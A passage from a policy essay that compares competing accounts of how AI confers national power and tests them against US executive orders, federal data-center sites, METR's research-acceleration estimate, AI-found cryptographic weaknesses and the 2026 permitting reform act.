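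They differ on where the data centers should go. Aschenbrenner wants the training clusters in the United States or close democratic allies, because a government with a cluster in its territory might steal the weights or seize the chips. This would be a smaller concern for a data center that only runs an ordinary model to answer customers' requests.

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared the forecasts with events up to May 2026 and found those about computing and energy more convincing than those about politics. Commercial deals and looser export controls had gone against the security response that Aschenbrenner expected. The construction he wanted therefore went ahead without much of the secrecy, as one would expect if companies were building for profit. This weakens the case that the construction shows Washington has adopted his view.

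### A Manhattan Project by recommendation

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress on economic and security relations with China, and its recommendations are not binding. In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, a chapter of its November 2024 report, the commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it.

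It named two steps. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The secretary of defense would give items that AI depends on a "DX" rating, the higher of two priority levels that the US government can attach to an order. A supplier must fill a DX order ahead of all others. If a data center's order for transformers had this rating, the data center would get them before a factory or utility that had ordered earlier. The rating would not increase the supply of transformers, at least at first. It would suit a government rushing to finish one project, but under the growth view it could do harm by diverting equipment from industries that also have to expand.

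Despite its name, the program lacks much of what made the Manhattan Project distinctive. The money would go to several companies rather than one. None of the chapter's recommendations covers protecting model weights. The closest would bar China-based investors from sitting on American technology startups' boards or receiving the startups' confidential information. The chapter's reasoning is also partly economic: whichever country leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power and "reap economic benefits far into the 21st century". Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters at the time that energy infrastructure was a major bottleneck for training large models, and gave faster data-center permits as an example of what the government could do.

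Elsewhere in the chapter, the commission asked Congress to consider restricting or banning imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and of grid equipment, including batteries and transformers, that Chinese companies can service or monitor remotely. The worry is that a rival might use this equipment to interfere with the grid. But the commission also says China has a near monopoly on battery manufacturing, so a ban would probably make American power more expensive and slower to build until other suppliers caught up.

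*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) repeats the call by Aschenbrenner and the commission for a national project, and restores the focus on security that the commission left out. Drawing on a year's work on how to set up such a project, it warns that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. If so, public money for a race would also speed up China's progress until the laboratories were secure.

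### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They agree with Aschenbrenner that a monopoly on superintelligence could be decisive, but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. In their view, if one state were about to get such a system, its rivals would have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and argue that it could keep any state from making a bid for dominance.

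A state sabotaging a rival's AI project might start by spying on it, then secretly corrupt a training run, then openly launch cyberattacks on the data center or its power supply. If all that failed, it could bomb the building. To keep the threat credible without starting a war by accident, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that states tell each other in advance how they would escalate, put AI data centers far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. They oppose a Manhattan Project for AI because satellites would reveal the huge data center it would need, and building one would invite an attack.

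MAIM makes sense only if a rival's AI progress depends on a small number of sites. Sabotage at a few points might stop a training run, but it would not stop a rival that was pulling ahead through thousands of factories and power stations. Besides deterrence, the authors want governments to track high-end chips and keep dangerous AI from terrorists, and they want the United States to make more of its own AI chips and drones.

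The nuclear comparison is imperfect because MAIM requires a state to attack first, on its own judgment that a rival's research has gone too far, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as one promising alternative to a race but sets out further problems. It argues that sabotage risks military escalation and would probably slow AI rather than stop it for good. Sabotage would also slow both sides, which defeats the purpose for a government that wants to win. If AI projects became very hard to sabotage through cyberattacks or other covert means, the only threat left would be a missile strike, "resulting in a dangerously unstable situation".

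Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer some of these objections by arguing that agreed escalation steps and remote sites would make a clash less likely and less deadly, and that they want to delay both sides. They also maintain that MAIM describes a situation states are already in, so the choice is between managing it and ignoring it. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja later responded to the complaint that nobody could tell when to act by proposing a red line at the point where AI takes over AI research from people. They also pointed out that AI companies are easy to spy on.

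The last reply gets weaker if governments follow Aschenbrenner's advice and run laboratories like Los Alamos. Such laboratories would be hard to observe and hard to hack, and *Against racing to AGI* expects the threat to depend on missiles in that case. Aschenbrenner's plan and MAIM therefore undermine each other, though both start from the same belief about superintelligence. A government that wanted MAIM to work might have to leave its own laboratories somewhat open to a rival's spies.

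### The prescriptions compared

The growth view has no founding document comparable to these three. The last column of the table below shows the implications of the models by Davidson, Binder and Sytsma.

| | Aschenbrenner | U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Growth view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Raise US output by tens of percent by 2030, chiefly for AI clusters | No target; limit Chinese grid equipment | No target; put AI sites far from cities | As much as possible, for factories as well as data centers |
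| Permitting | Cut reviews for data centers, plants and lines | Nothing in the recommendations | Not a priority | Cut delays for all kinds of industrial building |
| Model security | Protection against the best state spies | Nothing on weights | Keep weights from terrorists and other rogue groups | Useful, but a theft is not fatal |
| Exports | Keep training clusters and secrets at home or with close allies | Recommendations cover imports | Track advanced chips and stop smuggling | Sell to pay for growth, or withhold to slow copying |
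| Robots and factories | Follow from superintelligence | Restrict Chinese humanoid robots | Make AI chips and drones at home | Central, because they build more of themselves |
| Allies | A coalition of democracies | No part in the AGI program | Rivals cooperate against terrorists | Add to the bloc's share of world output |
| Time horizon | AGI by 2027, a state project by 2027 or 2028 | No date; contracts over several years | Open-ended | Ten years or more |

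Aschenbrenner differs only a little from the growth view in the rows on power and permitting, but much more in those on model security, robots and factories, and time.

### Telling the two views apart in practice

The differences in the table suggest several things to look for in a real policy, including whether it serves a few training sites or a whole supply chain. *Special Compute Zones*, a proposal from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, would create zones for very large AI data centers and estimates that a single training cluster could need as much as 5 gigawatts. The AI company Anthropic makes two sets of recommendations. For large training sites, it suggests leasing land that belongs to the Defense and Energy Departments, which would avoid state and local zoning, and conducting one NEPA review for data centers in general. For the country at large, it suggests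 faster permits for geothermal, gas and nuclear power. The recommendations for training sites fit either view, but the nationwide ones are hard to explain by the needs of one model.

Anthropic also points out that China added more than 400 gigawatts to its grid in a year, while the United States added several dozen. A 5-gigawatt cluster would take a little over 1% of China's addition, and even several dozen gigawatts would nominally be enough for several such clusters, although solar and wind capacity does not run all the time. If a single AI system will decide the outcome, the American problem is to get power to the right place by the right date. The tenfold difference matters mainly to someone who expects a contest between whole economies.

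How well a government protects model weights is another clue to whether it expects a single system to decide the contest. A government that expected this would be reckless to pay for the data center and leave the weights where a spy could copy them. If it spends heavily on power and hardly at all on security, it probably does not hold the single-system view, whatever its officials say about a race. Strong security is weaker evidence that a government does hold that view, because companies protect weights anyway as valuable property.

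Export policy is harder to interpret. Selling AI abroad counts against the single-system view when the sale includes the best models or enough chips to train one. Withholding AI fits both views, because Davidson worries about diffusion, but the views differ in what a government would withhold. Protecting one model requires restricting weights, training methods and advanced chips, while protecting a lead in growth would also require restricting robots, machine tools and the know-how for running automated factories. A government that restricts chips but freely exports its factory equipment may have military or commercial reasons, but it is following Davidson's argument only to a limited extent.

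The timing of a power project is a sharper test of whether a plan expects a single AI system to decide. In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought AGI was likely by 2027 and a government project by 2028. If so, a reactor due in 2036 would arrive eight years after the contest had begun in earnest, and gas generators at a single site might be worth almost any price. On the growth view, the reactor would still be useful in 2036, though late, because the feedback between income, hardware and output runs for a decade or more. However, the test depends on when officials expect AGI, because someone who expects one decisive model, but not until 2040, would also be happy with the reactor.

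Support for ordinary factories and robots is the best evidence of whether a state expects power to come from industrial output or from a single AI model. A state does not need humanoid robots to train a model, and subsidies for ordinary manufacturing make sense if industrial output is the source of power but are a distraction if a model is. Chip factories are weak evidence because a state needs chips under either view, and drones are weak evidence because any military might want them.

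By these tests, the commission's Manhattan Project is less of a single-system plan than its name suggests. It favors AI over other industries and sets AGI as the goal, but it divides the money among many companies, sets no deadline and has no measures on model weights. Its measures on robots keep out Chinese products but don't put any American robots into factories.

### Faster research at one company

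The single-system view also depends on whether a leader's research can speed up enough to leave rivals behind before they copy it. The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion, in part because it had missed the possibility that AI was already speeding up AI research substantially. Anthropic later gave METR access to internal data, which METR used in its November 2026 report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of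 the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

Suppose a company is six months ahead of a rival and doubles its pace while the rival does not. After a year, the company has made progress that would have taken 24 months at the old pace and the rival has made 12 months' worth, so the lead has grown from 6 months to 18. If the company had moved ten times as fast, as in Aschenbrenner's forecast, the lead would have grown to nine and a half years. If both companies had doubled their pace, the lead would still be six months when measured at the old pace, but the rival could now cover that distance in three months.

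The METR estimate is for one company and does not rule out a similar speed-up at others. It is a sign that the feedback both Aschenbrenner and Sytsma describe has begun, at a fifth of the speed Aschenbrenner had in mind. That comparison is rough, because one figure measures task performance and the other measures algorithms. The estimate does not favor the single-system view over the growth view, because an intelligence explosion was also the usual route to a very large economic lead in RAND's simulations. Faster research would favor the single-system view only if it produced a capability that disarms or cripples a rival at once.

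### Weaknesses in the encryption of the internet

Something closer to such a capability appeared a few weeks later. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) credits the discoveries to the models, while the companies credit their researchers.

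A warning had come in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two improved attacks that researchers had found with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme. The other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, that scrambles data in fewer rounds than the real one. Neither attack affected any system in use, but by December AI had helped to find weaknesses in systems that people rely on every day.

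A broken cipher is the kind of weakness that Mitre's "wonder weapon" would exploit. A state that kept the discovery secret might be able to read its rivals' messages until they changed their encryption. It could also read messages it had intercepted and stored years earlier. The companies acted as though the danger was real. They told the US government first, restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models and published neither their methods nor exact dates. The single-system view calls for this secrecy, and the companies adopted it without a Manhattan Project.

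Yet the companies made the discovery separately, within the same few months. Neither could have kept a monopoly on it for long, even with perfect security, because the weaknesses are in the mathematics and anyone with a good enough model can look for them. The companies are withholding the dates, so outsiders cannot tell whether the first was ahead by days or by months. The case is less conclusive about countries. Both companies are American and reported to Washington, so for a time the United States may have had an advantage that no rival shared. Anthropic and OpenAI did not expect the advantage to last, and one reason they gave for moving quickly was that "American labs are not the only research labs".

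A defense was also available before the attack. Cryptographers designed the newer American standards to withstand quantum computers, using different mathematics that does not share the weaknesses. The National Security Agency had called three days earlier for the most sensitive government networks to switch to such encryption faster. In *Feds*, an article for the news site The Record, Matishak and Martin (2026) quote US officials as finding no "immediate and widespread threat". The two companies intend to finish switching their systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

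Most organizations will take longer. If Chinese laboratories are a year or less behind, they could find the same weaknesses while many American hospitals, utilities and small firms still use the old encryption. The damage would then depend less on which country made the discovery than on how fast each country's institutions can replace a technology embedded in nearly everything they own. Ding considers this ability decisive for national power.

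## American presidential orders and plans, 2024 to 2026

A president can lease federal land, tell agencies which permits to handle first and attach conditions to federal help, but cannot rewrite environmental statutes or overrule a state's utility regulator. Joe Biden and Donald Trump both used their powers to speed up data-center construction, and both gave competition with other countries as a reason. Their choices about what to build and how well to guard it are the best evidence of which account of AI and national power, if any, each had in mind.

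### The 2024 memorandum

Biden explained his reasoning in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a directive to the military, the intelligence agencies and other departments. He argued that AI depended on computing power, so the country had to keep designing the most sophisticated AI chips and building the most advanced computing facilities to stay ahead. He told his chief of staff's office to coordinate faster permits for data centers and for the clean power plants, power lines and fiber-optic cables that serve them.

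The memorandum also deals at length with espionage and safety. Intelligence officials had to list the points in the AI supply chain that a foreign power could disrupt. Agencies had to guard "critical technical artifacts", meaning anything that would make a powerful model much cheaper to recreate. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute would test frontier models before release if their developers agreed.

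The memorandum presents economic growth as one benefit of leading in AI, alongside military uses and the avoidance of strategic surprise. Even Biden's national economic adviser, Lael Brainard (2024), put leadership in frontier AI first. Her *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum* described chip factories, data centers and clean energy as what the country needed to keep its preeminence.

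### Biden's order: frontier data centers by the end of 2027

Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. The order was mainly about "frontier AI data centers", which it defined as those that could produce a model roughly equal to or better than the best in existence. Biden wanted companies to build them on federal land at their own expense.

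The secretaries of defense and energy each had until February 28, 2025, to find at least three suitable sites, if possible. Companies would then bid, and the secretaries would announce the winners by June 30. Agencies would aim to issue every permit by the end of 2025 so that construction could start by January 1, 2026. The data centers could then run at full capacity by December 31, 2027, a two-year schedule that matches the low end of the IEA's range for the data center alone.

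Biden's rules on electricity made the schedule harder to meet. Each company had to obtain enough new clean power to match its data center's use hour by hour, from plants able to deliver it to the site. Solar panels alone could not do this, because data centers also run at night. Gas plants counted as clean only if they captured at least 90% of their carbon dioxide and stored it permanently. The order's stated aim was to keep data centers from taking clean power from other customers or raising emissions. Biden (2025), in *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership*, described the measures as a way to speed up the clean energy transition without new costs for American families. Climate policy explains why the order included rules that would probably slow construction, while the growth view and the single-system view do not.

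The security conditions fit the single-system view better. Companies on federal sites had to follow standards for protecting their buildings, computers and model weights. They had to report who was investing in the project, and the government could exclude investors on national security grounds. They also had to let the AI Safety Institute help evaluate models developed or run at the site, and they had to offer those models to the government for national security uses at market rates or better.

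Biden's order was the closest either president came to a policy for the single-system view. It focused on frontier training, protected model weights and set a deadline of 2027, the year in which Aschenbrenner expected AGI. But it did not concentrate the effort in one project. Biden wanted at least six sites, one of them for a group of small or medium-sized organizations if a good enough proposal came in. Companies had to plan to offer spare computing capacity to startups. He also asked for a list of up to ten sites where new nuclear plants could serve data centers by the end of 2035, which would be far too late if one model settled the contest in 2027.

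### Trump's order: permits for a supply chain

On July 23, 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order and replaced it with Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). Its opening lines are about manufacturing as much as AI, and in them Trump promises "bold, large-scale industrial plans" to extend the American lead in critical industries.

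| | Biden's order | Trump's order |
|---|---|---|
| Main beneficiaries | Frontier data centers on federal land | Large AI data centers and their suppliers, on any land |
| Date for full operation | End of 2027 | None |
| Electricity | New clean power, matched hour by hour | Gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal named; no limit on emissions |
| Model weights | Security standards required | No conditions |
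| Government evaluation of models | Required on federal sites | No conditions |
| Money | Companies pay all costs | Possible loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements |

Trump's order defines a data center project as one that adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand for AI, including training models and running them for customers. That threshold is high for an ordinary data center, but the 5-gigawatt frontier training cluster in IFP's proposal would be 50 times larger.

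The order also covers "components", which include transmission lines, gas pipelines, substations, transformers, turbines, nuclear and coal equipment, chips, networking equipment and data storage. A project to install these components, or a factory that makes them, can qualify for help if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, if it protects national security, or if the secretary of defense, interior, commerce or energy approves it. The $500 million test matters mainly to suppliers, because a data center must already exceed 100 megawatts to count as a data center project. A transformer factory, which needs far less electricity, could qualify on the $500 million commitment alone.

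Qualifying projects get help with environmental reviews in two main ways. One is the categorical exclusion, a rule that exempts a type of action from detailed NEPA study because the agency has found that it normally has no significant effect on the environment. Trump gave agencies ten days to identify existing exclusions that might apply and told the White House's Council on Environmental Quality to work with them on new ones. The order created no exclusions itself, so each agency still had to adopt any new ones and be ready to defend them in court.

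The other concerns federal money. NEPA already exempts financial help when an agency has little control over how the recipient uses it. Trump's order presumes this is so whenever the help covers less than half of a project's cost. A $400 million federal loan for a $1 billion turbine factory would therefore trigger no review, while a $600 million loan might. The presumption applies only to the money, so if the same factory needed a federal permit to fill in a wetland, the permit could still require a review.

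The order also relies on FAST-41, a process for tracking permits named after title 41 of the Fixing America's Surface Transportation Act, a highway law. An agency refers a project to the federal Permitting Council, whose director can list it on a public website with a schedule for its reviews. Eligible projects can then become "covered projects", for which the council coordinates the agencies' work. FAST-41 lets developers see which agency is late, but it does not waive any permits.

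Other provisions reduce the number of separate decisions. Trump told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to rewrite rules under the main pollution laws and to find contaminated industrial land that developers could reuse. The Army was to consider a single nationwide permit for work in rivers and wetlands. At sites the Interior and Energy Departments chose, a single consultation would cover how ten years of common construction work would affect endangered species. Both departments were to offer federal land to developers, and the Defense Department could lease land on military bases.

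### From training sites to suppliers

The shift from frontier training sites to a supply chain moves policy toward the growth view. An electrical transformer factory can supply hospitals and car plants as well as data centers, and remains useful whichever company has the best model. Trump also dropped the conditions on model weights, which counts against the single-system view unless he was relying on other measures to protect the weights.

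The orders differ less than they seem to. Biden had already asked the Energy Department to publish forecasts of transformer supply and to consider buying transformers for resale, so that American manufacturers could count on steady demand. He had also told agencies to assign staff to AI permits and to look for categorical exclusions of their own. Most of this was meant to help data centers on federal sites, whereas Trump made the suppliers eligible in their own right. Trump's list also leaves out much of the economy. A shipyard or a robot factory would not normally qualify, because data centers do not depend on it.

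The order's choice of energy sources fits less well with the growth view. It names gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment and extends to other "dispatchable baseload" sources, meaning plants that can run steadily and on demand. It does not name wind or solar. Data centers need a steady supply, but a government seeking as much electricity as possible would also have reason to add solar panels and batteries. Preferences among fuels probably shaped Trump's order, as they had shaped Biden's.

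### The AI Action Plan

Trump released a broader plan on the same day. According to the law firm Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), it contains more than 90 federal actions under three headings: innovation, domestic infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. Six months later, the Council of Economic Advisers, the president's in-house economists, summarized the infrastructure proposals, which include new NEPA exclusions for data centers, better management of the existing grid, upgrades to power lines, and priority for building and connecting new power plants using a variety of energy sources.

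The council justified the grid proposals with a forecast that data centers would grow from 4% of American electricity demand in 2023 to between 7% and 12% by 2028. That is a large increase for an industry most utilities could once ignore, but other customers would still account for at least 88% of demand. A better-run grid would help them too, so the proposals fit both the growth view and a simple concern for reliable power.

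A tax law that Trump signed earlier that month may matter as much to builders as the plan. It lets companies deduct the full cost of data-center equipment immediately instead of over several years. The deduction also covers many other kinds of investment, so it would fit the growth view, but Republicans have favored such deductions for reasons unrelated to AI.

### How much growth the White House expects

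The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, published in January 2026, is the fullest official statement of the growth view. The title refers to the Industrial Revolution, when industrializing countries pulled away from the rest of the world, and the Council asks whether AI could cause a second divergence. It then reviews existing estimates of AI's effect on output. The table lists the estimates that cover a fixed period, and its last column converts each total into extra growth per year.

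| Study | Effect on GDP | Period | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.9% to 1.6% | 10 years | 0.1% to 0.2% |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 1.5% | 10 years | 0.1% |
| Oxford Economics | 1.8% to 4% | 8 years | 0.2% to 0.5% |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% | 10 years | 0.7% |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 1% to 15% | 10 years | 0.1% to 1.4% |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | 20% to 45% | 10 years | 1.8% to 3.8% |

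Even the highest of these would raise American growth only from about 2% a year to about 6%. Davidson's scenario, in which output doubles every couple of years, requires growth of around 40% a year.

The council cites one estimate of that size, a 2001 calculation by the economist Robin Hanson that if AI could do every human task, the economy would grow by 45% a year, doubling in slightly under two years. The council sets this case aside, calling AGI important but "generally outside the scope of our current analysis". It may privately expect more than this, but the official case for AI and growth is based on AI that replaces only part of human labor, and its estimates are closer to those of Jones and Tonetti than to Davidson's.

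The council expects equally large gains from its other policies. It projects that deregulation across the economy will add 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points to growth each year for two decades, about as much per year as Goldman Sachs expects from AI. If the White House expected explosive growth from AI, it would be unlikely to rank deregulation alongside it.

The paper also reports that AI-related investment raised GDP at an annualized rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025, or by about 0.65% over the six months. The council suggests that this rules out the lowest few estimates in the table. That does not follow, because GDP includes the cost of a data center as soon as a company builds it, even if nobody ever puts it to good use. The low estimates are of how much more the economy will produce once people use AI. The council acknowledges in a footnote that the 1.3% precedes any gain in productivity.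 Although the figure strongly suggests that companies were building on a huge scale, it is poor evidence of how the data centers will affect growth.

Private investors put $109 billion into AI in the United States in 2024 and $9 billion in China, although the paper also gives an estimate of $56 billion in Chinese public spending for 2025. The American lead in models is much narrower. Seven countries have a model among the world's best 200, and the last of them, Israel, is only 11 months behind the United States. If heavy investment alone produced a lasting lead, the gap would probably be wider by now. An 11-month lead might still be enough if research speeds up a hundredfold, as Kokotajlo expects.

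The council wants the United States to achieve "global dominance through technology exports" and praises Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. Davidson's worry about diffusion applies to such exports. The dominance the council wants is like that of a company with the largest market share, and foreign countries could also grow quickly under it.

### Later orders

Trump signed another order on December 11, 2025, aimed at state AI laws. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that American leadership in AI will promote national and economic security and "dominance across many domains". The phrase suggests something broader than a single weapon, but it is too vague to explain how AI leads to power.

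In August 2026, Trump declared a national emergency over the bulk-power system, the large power plants and high-voltage lines that supply local utilities. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the order is meant to protect the system's security and integrity. Data centers depend on that system, but so do other electricity users, and presidents had reason to worry about attacks on the grid long before the AI boom.

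A month later, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The new name applies to AI in general, so it does not indicate that the White House expects the superintelligence described in Aschenbrenner's essays. The accord that technology companies signed the same day is better evidence about policy. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. This approach differs considerably from a state project that takes over the leading laboratories.

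### What has happened on federal land

The Energy Department named 16 possible data-center sites in April 2025, while Biden's order was still in force. By late 2026, the best-documented results were at four places that once made materials for nuclear weapons.

| Site | Developer | Plan | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy, part of Japan's SoftBank | 10 GW data center; 10 GW of new power, 9.2 GW of it from gas | Groundbreaking in March 2026; phases due from 2028 to 2032 |
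| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield, with NextEra for power | 1.8 GW data center; 2 GW of gas power and up to 2.6 GW of batteries | Developers chosen in July 2026; completion expected in 2031 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | Data center with 2 GW of power on site | Chosen in July 2026 to negotiate a lease |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | Two sites offered in October 2025 | Department not accepting proposals as of August 2026 |

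The figures for Ohio come from the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026), and those for Kentucky from its *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) covers South Carolina. Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* reports that the department asked companies for proposals in Tennessee, then turned its attention to Ohio and Kentucky. Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium for the original Manhattan Project, has no data center project.

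Neither Portsmouth nor Paducah would have met Biden's terms. Both will finish years after his 2027 deadline and rely on gas plants, which under those terms would have had to capture their carbon dioxide.

Portsmouth is by far the largest of the four. Running at full power all year, a 10-gigawatt data center would use about 88 terawatt-hours, equal to 18% of what all the world's data centers used in 2025. Ten gigawatts is also the size of the cluster Aschenbrenner expected in 2028. The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reports in *Route 23, Ohio* that the first phase is due in 2028 and the last in 2032.

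Most of the site is for one laboratory, OpenAI. Forster (2026) reported the company's plans in August in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*, and Cape Fear Advisors put OpenAI's share at about 8 gigawatts. The length of the lease weighs against the single-system view, although the concentration in one laboratory appears to favor it. The lease runs for 20 years, much longer than a race to build one model would last on Aschenbrenner's timetable. A long lease on a data center that opens in stages also fits a company that has many customers and plans to keep selling AI into the 2040s.

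The government had other reasons for the project. Reuters' *Japan's SoftBank and AEP strike public-private deal for Ohio natural gas power* (2026) describes the power plant as part of a trade deal between the United States and Japan. According to w.media's *U.S. DoE and DoC partner with SoftBank and AEP* (2026), the deal includes $33.3 billion of Japanese money for the plant. Analysts interviewed for Gearino's *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed* (2026) saw more risk than promise in the plant.

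At Paducah, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that federal land would help the United States win the AI race. His department also promised lower electricity bills, 8,000 construction jobs, 600 permanent jobs and a new use for land that the government is still cleaning up. The promise of lower bills depends on the campus having power to spare. Its gas plants will have only 11% more capacity than the data center needs, well below the 30% to 70% that the IEA finds necessary for a data center supplying itself from gas. The batteries can cover only short gaps, so when a large gas unit is out of service, the campus may have to take electricity from its neighbors instead of supplying them.

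Federal land also helps developers get around local resistance. *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (Society of Environmental Journalists, 2026), a news summary, gives growing opposition to data centers as one reason for the program. But projects on federal land are still subject to state authority. When the department announced the Paducah project, Kentucky's Public Service Commission still had to approve the agreement to supply it with power. In Ohio, *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (Salley, 2026) describes applications to the state's environmental agency in October for a development that had spread from the federal site onto nearby private land.

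The administration has also supported a data-center developer in court. In June 2026, the Justice Department intervened on the side of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power one of its data centers. The Defense Department argued that the data center was critical to national security. According to *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (DiGangi, 2026), the Defense Department disclosed that the military had used xAI's model, Grok, to fire thousands of missiles in the war with Iran. The argument was about an existing military use of a commercial model that had several American competitors. The government could therefore make a national security case for the turbines without expecting explosive growth or a weapon that nobody else could build.

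## The permitting overhaul Congress passed in December 2026

Trump's 2025 order could speed up environmental reviews only as far as existing statutes allowed. In December 2026, Congress changed those statutes by passing the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (H.R. 2347), which Trump signed on December 3. According to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* (2026), the Act is the biggest overhaul in decades of how the federal government approves energy and infrastructure projects. Most data centers need little or no federal permission, so the Act will affect AI mainly through power lines, pipelines and power plants.

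### How a NEPA review works

Before a federal agency takes a "major federal action," such as leasing public land, it decides how closely to study the environmental effects. Most actions fall under a categorical exclusion and need no detailed study. If the effects are uncertain, the agency writes an environmental assessment, a fairly short study that ends in either a finding of no significant impact or a decision to study further.

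If the agency expects significant effects, it must prepare an environmental impact statement. It announces the study, asks the public what the study should cover, publishes a draft and takes comments. It can issue the permit only after it publishes a final version that responds to the comments.

Opponents who think the agency missed something can sue. Until December 2026 they sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal agencies, which gave them six years to file. A judge who found the agency's environmental study inadequate could cancel the permit or stop construction while the agency redid it. Judges could not reject a project for harming the environment, because NEPA requires agencies only to study the harm.

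### How much delay reviews and lawsuits cause

The White House puts the average permitting review for an energy project at 4.5 years, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). NEPA reviews commonly take five years or more, according to an Associated Press story, MPR News' *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). These figures are for large projects and measure how long a review lasts rather than how long it delays construction. A developer can arrange financing, equipment and state permits during the review.

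Joule Post also summarizes two studies of lawsuits. Resources for the Future, an American research organization, studied solar and wind projects that had completed a full environmental impact statement. Opponents had sued over nearly a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects. Projects that faced a lawsuit took 53 months to reach operation, and the others took 38. The Breakthrough Institute, another research organization, reviewed 387 NEPA cases that federal appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won 71% of the challenges to energy projects, but the litigation delayed those projects by an average of 3.9 years.

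Ending lawsuits would save less time than these figures suggest. Even if lawsuits caused the whole 15-month difference, and the difference was the same for solar and wind, preventing them would save an average of about 5 months per solar project and 7.5 months per wind project, because many projects faced no lawsuit. Opponents also tend to sue over large and disputed projects, which might have taken longer anyway. The Breakthrough Institute's average comes from cases that reached an appeals court, which are probably the slowest. But agencies that expect to defend their work in court have a reason to write longer reviews for every project, and comparing projects with and without lawsuits cannot detect that delay.

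### Shorter reviews and weaker lawsuits

The Act's seven titles cover NEPA, clean water, endangered species, "project certainty," electric transmission, energy permitting and historic preservation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026), which summarizes the bill as senators introduced it.

Several NEPA provisions reduce the number of projects that need a full review. The bill added exclusions to the definition of a major federal action, including for projects with limited federal involvement. It let an agency combine two or more categorical exclusions to cover one project, such as one for a power line and another for its access road. Agencies could not combine overlapping exclusions that have limits on size, acreage or cost, because that would let them get around the limits. An agency could also accept an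 equivalent state or tribal review instead of doing its own, and the lead agency's decision on how much study a project needs would bind the other agencies. R Street Institute's *BAAJA Blast Part 2* (2026) describes new exclusions for putting better wires on existing transmission lines and for upgrading existing gas pipelines.

Congress set time limits for NEPA reviews in 2023. The new bill tightened them and added unusual penalties. The environmental lawyer David Bookbinder (2026) describes the penalties in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a memo opposing the bill. If an agency missed a deadline, the senior career officials responsible for the review would have to spend at least half of each workweek fixing the problem. The head of the agency could not travel more than 25 miles on official business until the agency had finished. Only the secretary of defense was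 exempt. Bookbinder questions whether the penalties are constitutional, but developers can also go to court to enforce the deadlines.

The table shows the main changes to lawsuits and water permits.

| | Before the Act | Under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Time to sue over a NEPA review | Up to six years | 150 days |
| Where a case begins | Usually a federal district court | The federal appeals court for the project's region |
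| Who can sue | Anyone the decision harmed, over an issue that any commenter raised | Only people who raised the issue in their own comments and allege direct harm |
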